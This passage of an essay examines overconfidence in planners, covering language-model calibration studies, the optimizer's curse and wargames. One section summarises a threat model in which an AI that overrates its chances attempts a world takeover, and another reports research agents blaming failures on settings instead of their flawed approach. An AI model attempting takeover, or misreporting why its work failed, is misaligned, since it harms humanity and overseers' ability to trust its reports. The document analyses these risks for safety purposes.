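| Gives it a 70% chance | Declines | 0 |
| Gives it a 70% chance and can test it first | Attacks only if the test confirms it | +0.2 |

These averages assume that 70% is the right figure and that the test is free and always correct.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models a similar choice. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. Accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could complete would have earned 50 cents per offer. Every model overestimated its chances. The models' decisions were roughly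 rational given those estimates, so their poor choices came from the estimates. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they gained experience, mainly because they declined more offers after failing. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

### An AI that wrongly expects to win

McCluskey's 2023 post was mainly about an AI that overestimates its chances of taking over the world. He assumed that AI would improve at no more than five times its recent speed and that many different AIs would be near the frontier. He also assumed that these AIs would not be much more cautious than people, that some would have goals that gave them a reason to seize power, and that they would differ in how accurately they judged their own abilities. He concluded that an AI that wrongly believed it could conquer the world would probably come before one that could, and would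 try first. He put the chance of something like this at over 10% if his assumptions about speed and rivalry held.

The number of AIs matters because the first to act will tend to be one that overrates itself. Suppose that ten AIs each have a 30% chance of succeeding, and that each would try if it put its chance above 60%. If their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, any one AI has only a 7% chance of overrating itself enough to try, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will. Copies of a single model would probably share their errors, so ten copies would carry less of this risk than ten different models.

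McCluskey thought that an AI would become well calibrated if it took long enough to mature, but that rivalry could force it to act before an AI with different goals did. Even a sensible AI might therefore act before it was sure of its causal model. He expected early AIs to be well calibrated about things they could easily test, but saw no reason to expect this for new kinds of interaction with people. Waiting would also make an AI's intentions harder to judge, because an AI that was strong enough to have some chance of winning but did nothing might be harmless or might be waiting for better odds.

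Others hope that a failed attempt would warn governments and persuade them to act, and it might. But safeguards that stopped a reckless AI might not stop a more capable one that attacked only when it was confident of winning. The failed attempt could also do extreme harm. McCluskey lists possible outcomes ranging from a fire alarm to a century of lost progress to a lifeless Earth.

The assumption about goals seems the most open to dispute, since an AI that didn't want to seize power wouldn't try, however badly it misjudged its chances. But a planner with no hostile aims can overrate a plan for much the same reason, when it compares many plans and picks the one that looks best.

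### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose an army compares ten plans, each of which would gain 50 kilometres on average. Its estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres. The highest estimate will typically be about 65 kilometres, about 1.5 standard deviations too high, because the army has picked the plan it overestimated most. With a hundred plans the overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations, and with a thousand it is about 3.2. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

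The curse is weaker when some options are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. If each is one standard deviation better than the next, the overestimate falls to 0.54. With gaps of three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate.

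The remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the planner would have expected of such a plan before analysing it:

corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and σ is that of the errors. If all plans are equally good, τ is zero and the planner should ignore the estimates entirely. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 10 kilometres, w is one half:

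| Plans compared | Highest estimate, on average | Corrected estimate | True value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 km | 60.9 km | 60.9 km |
| 100 | 85.5 km | 67.7 km | 67.7 km |

Comparing more plans still helps here, since the chosen plan gains about 7 kilometres more. But the uncorrected overestimate also grows, from 11 kilometres to 18, so an AI that can compare far more plans than a human staff can needs the correction more.

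The correction can also change which plan looks best. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by about 20 either way, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. Similarly, a familiar plan with a modest estimate may be better than a novel one with a high estimate.

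Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". It works only if the planner knows roughly how wrong its estimates could be. If it thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 5 kilometres when the true figure is 10, it will set w at 0.8 and expect the best of ten plans to gain 67 kilometres instead of 61.

A mistake that affects every plan is worse. Suppose all ten estimates are 20 kilometres too high because the planner's causal model includes the false assumption that the enemy is short of fuel. If the prior comes from the same model, both the prior and the corrected estimate will also be 20 kilometres too high. Learning the prior from the estimates themselves, using the hierarchical methods that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) discusses, won't reveal the mistake, because adding 20 kilometres to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged. The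 planner would need evidence from outside the model, such as how far similar attacks got.

### How well AI agents predict their own success

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's forecast chance of solving each one averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10%.

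The optimiser's curse probably explains part of this gap, because a model that searches a large field for problems it can solve tends to pick those where it has overestimated its chances. Ordinary overconfidence may explain the rest, and the experiment can't separate the two. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. McCluskey had expected good calibration where tests are easy. Proofs are easy to test, because a program can check them, but Sol Ultra had apparently not learned how often its own attempts at open problems succeed.

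Other studies from 2026 also found that models were usually overconfident, in most cases by a smaller margin. The figures below come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) and *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026):

| Date in 2026 | Model | Task | Average forecast | Success rate |
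|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.2 Codex | Fixing software, judged after the attempt | 73% | 35% |
| February | Gemini 3 Pro | Fixing software, judged after the attempt | 77% | 22% |
| February | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixing software, judged after the attempt | 61% | 27% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions on which it was at least 90% confident | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| October | GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, judged beforehand | 86% | 73% |
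| October | GLM-5.2 | Harder command-line tasks, judged beforehand | 77% | 62% |

GLM-5.2 lowered its forecasts for the harder tasks, but not quite enough. The two small models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were overconfident by 22 to 41 percentage points.

Some newer models make the opposite mistake. In *AgentTime*, a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild computer programs from scratch and then score their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. However, Opus 5's real scores averaged 97%, which left it little room to guess too high. On one program, the two models scored only 7% and 14.5%, but both guessed around 70%.

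On long tasks, a planner also needs to know that it is failing while it can still change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. When one successful run and one failed run were compared at random, final confidence was higher in the successful run about 85% of the time. Halfway through, this was true only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence concerned an approach they later dropped. The researchers recommend using final confidence to decide whether to start again, but this is of little use when the task can't be restarted, as when an army has already lost.

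Changes in an AI's confidence during a task can also mislead. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident during 97% of its software tasks, but its confidence fell by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail. Barkan and colleagues found that older Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In an example from *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent doing AI research wrote "Returns should improve substantially" without running a basic check. Its method later scored about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method it was trying to beat.

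Training can help an AI judge when it is likely to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent when its stated confidence matched the outcomes of its attempts at simulated household tasks. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that more information about the task reduced overconfidence, while more reasoning made almost no difference. Hathidara's method depends on many attempts with known outcomes, which don't exist for a new kind of war.

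### Overconfident people

People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting which trivia questions they would get right. To compare models with people on long projects like those in the table, we would need people's forecasts on the same tasks.

In a 2006 wargame experiment, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues found that players overestimated how well they would do, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Overconfidence may not have caused the attacks, because players who already wanted to attack may have exaggerated their chances. But the experiment shows that the combination McCluskey feared in an AI also occurs in people.

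Overconfidence may sometimes help. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) describes a theory that overconfidence can strengthen resolve and help to bluff an opponent, and reports that it had advantages in a simulation of war. A planner could get some of the benefit of bluffing by sounding confident while keeping an accurate private estimate.

A person who reviews an AI's plan may add another error by trusting the plan because it reads well. AI reviewers do this. In one of the software tasks, an AI that had seen only the problem gave its solution a 45% chance of working and identified the main risk. Another copy of the model then saw the finished code, judged the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Human reviewers may react differently, but a fluent military plan gives them the same kind of false reassurance and may hide omissions like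 those in the mission analysis tests.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the new instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures.

### Checks before an irreversible step

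An AI can start to check its causal model by comparing its past predictions with what happened. If it gives 20 independent predictions a 90% chance each and only 12 come true, the probability of a result that bad through luck alone is well below one in a thousand. The AI can also use this record to correct later forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to fit its actual results improved their calibration far more than the search for bugs did. But the correction works only while new tasks resemble the old ones. Predictions about a single campaign may also share an assumption, so one mistake could cause all 20 to fail.

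Small trials can test such an assumption if the army can stop or reverse them. In the eight-step example, the plan is worth attempting only if the shared assumption is at least 77% likely. Suppose that a trial, such as sending a few vehicles along a difficult road, succeeds 90% of the time if the assumption is true and 50% of the time if it is false. One success would raise the chance that the assumption is true from 70% to 81%, just enough to make the plan worthwhile. One failure would lower it to 32%. But a trial may reveal the plan to an intelligent enemy, and a road that carries ten vehicles may not carry a thousand.

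Planners also need to know which assumption to test. To help find it, a second team could draw a different causal graph that fits the same evidence, then look for an observation that the two graphs predict differently. Asking several AIs for their opinions is a poor substitute. On the software tasks, models from three companies agreed 87% of the time when forecasting whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the models looked for bugs instead, they agreed 44% of the time and were right in 38% of those cases.

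Planners can then decide in advance what would make them abandon the plan. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a safe system must notice when the assumptions behind its safety no longer hold, as when a self-driving car meets worse visibility than its testers allowed for. In a campaign, planners might agree to call off the main attack if the enemy moves its reserve before a certain date. Writing this condition down makes it harder to explain away a failure, as *ResearchGym*'s agents tended to do when they blamed poor results on settings or short training times although the approach itself was wrong.

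In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the Schema harness cancelled a plan as soon as one prediction failed. In a war, one failed prediction may be bad luck, so the planners would have to decide how many failures to accept. They would also have to check for failures while they could still call off the attack.
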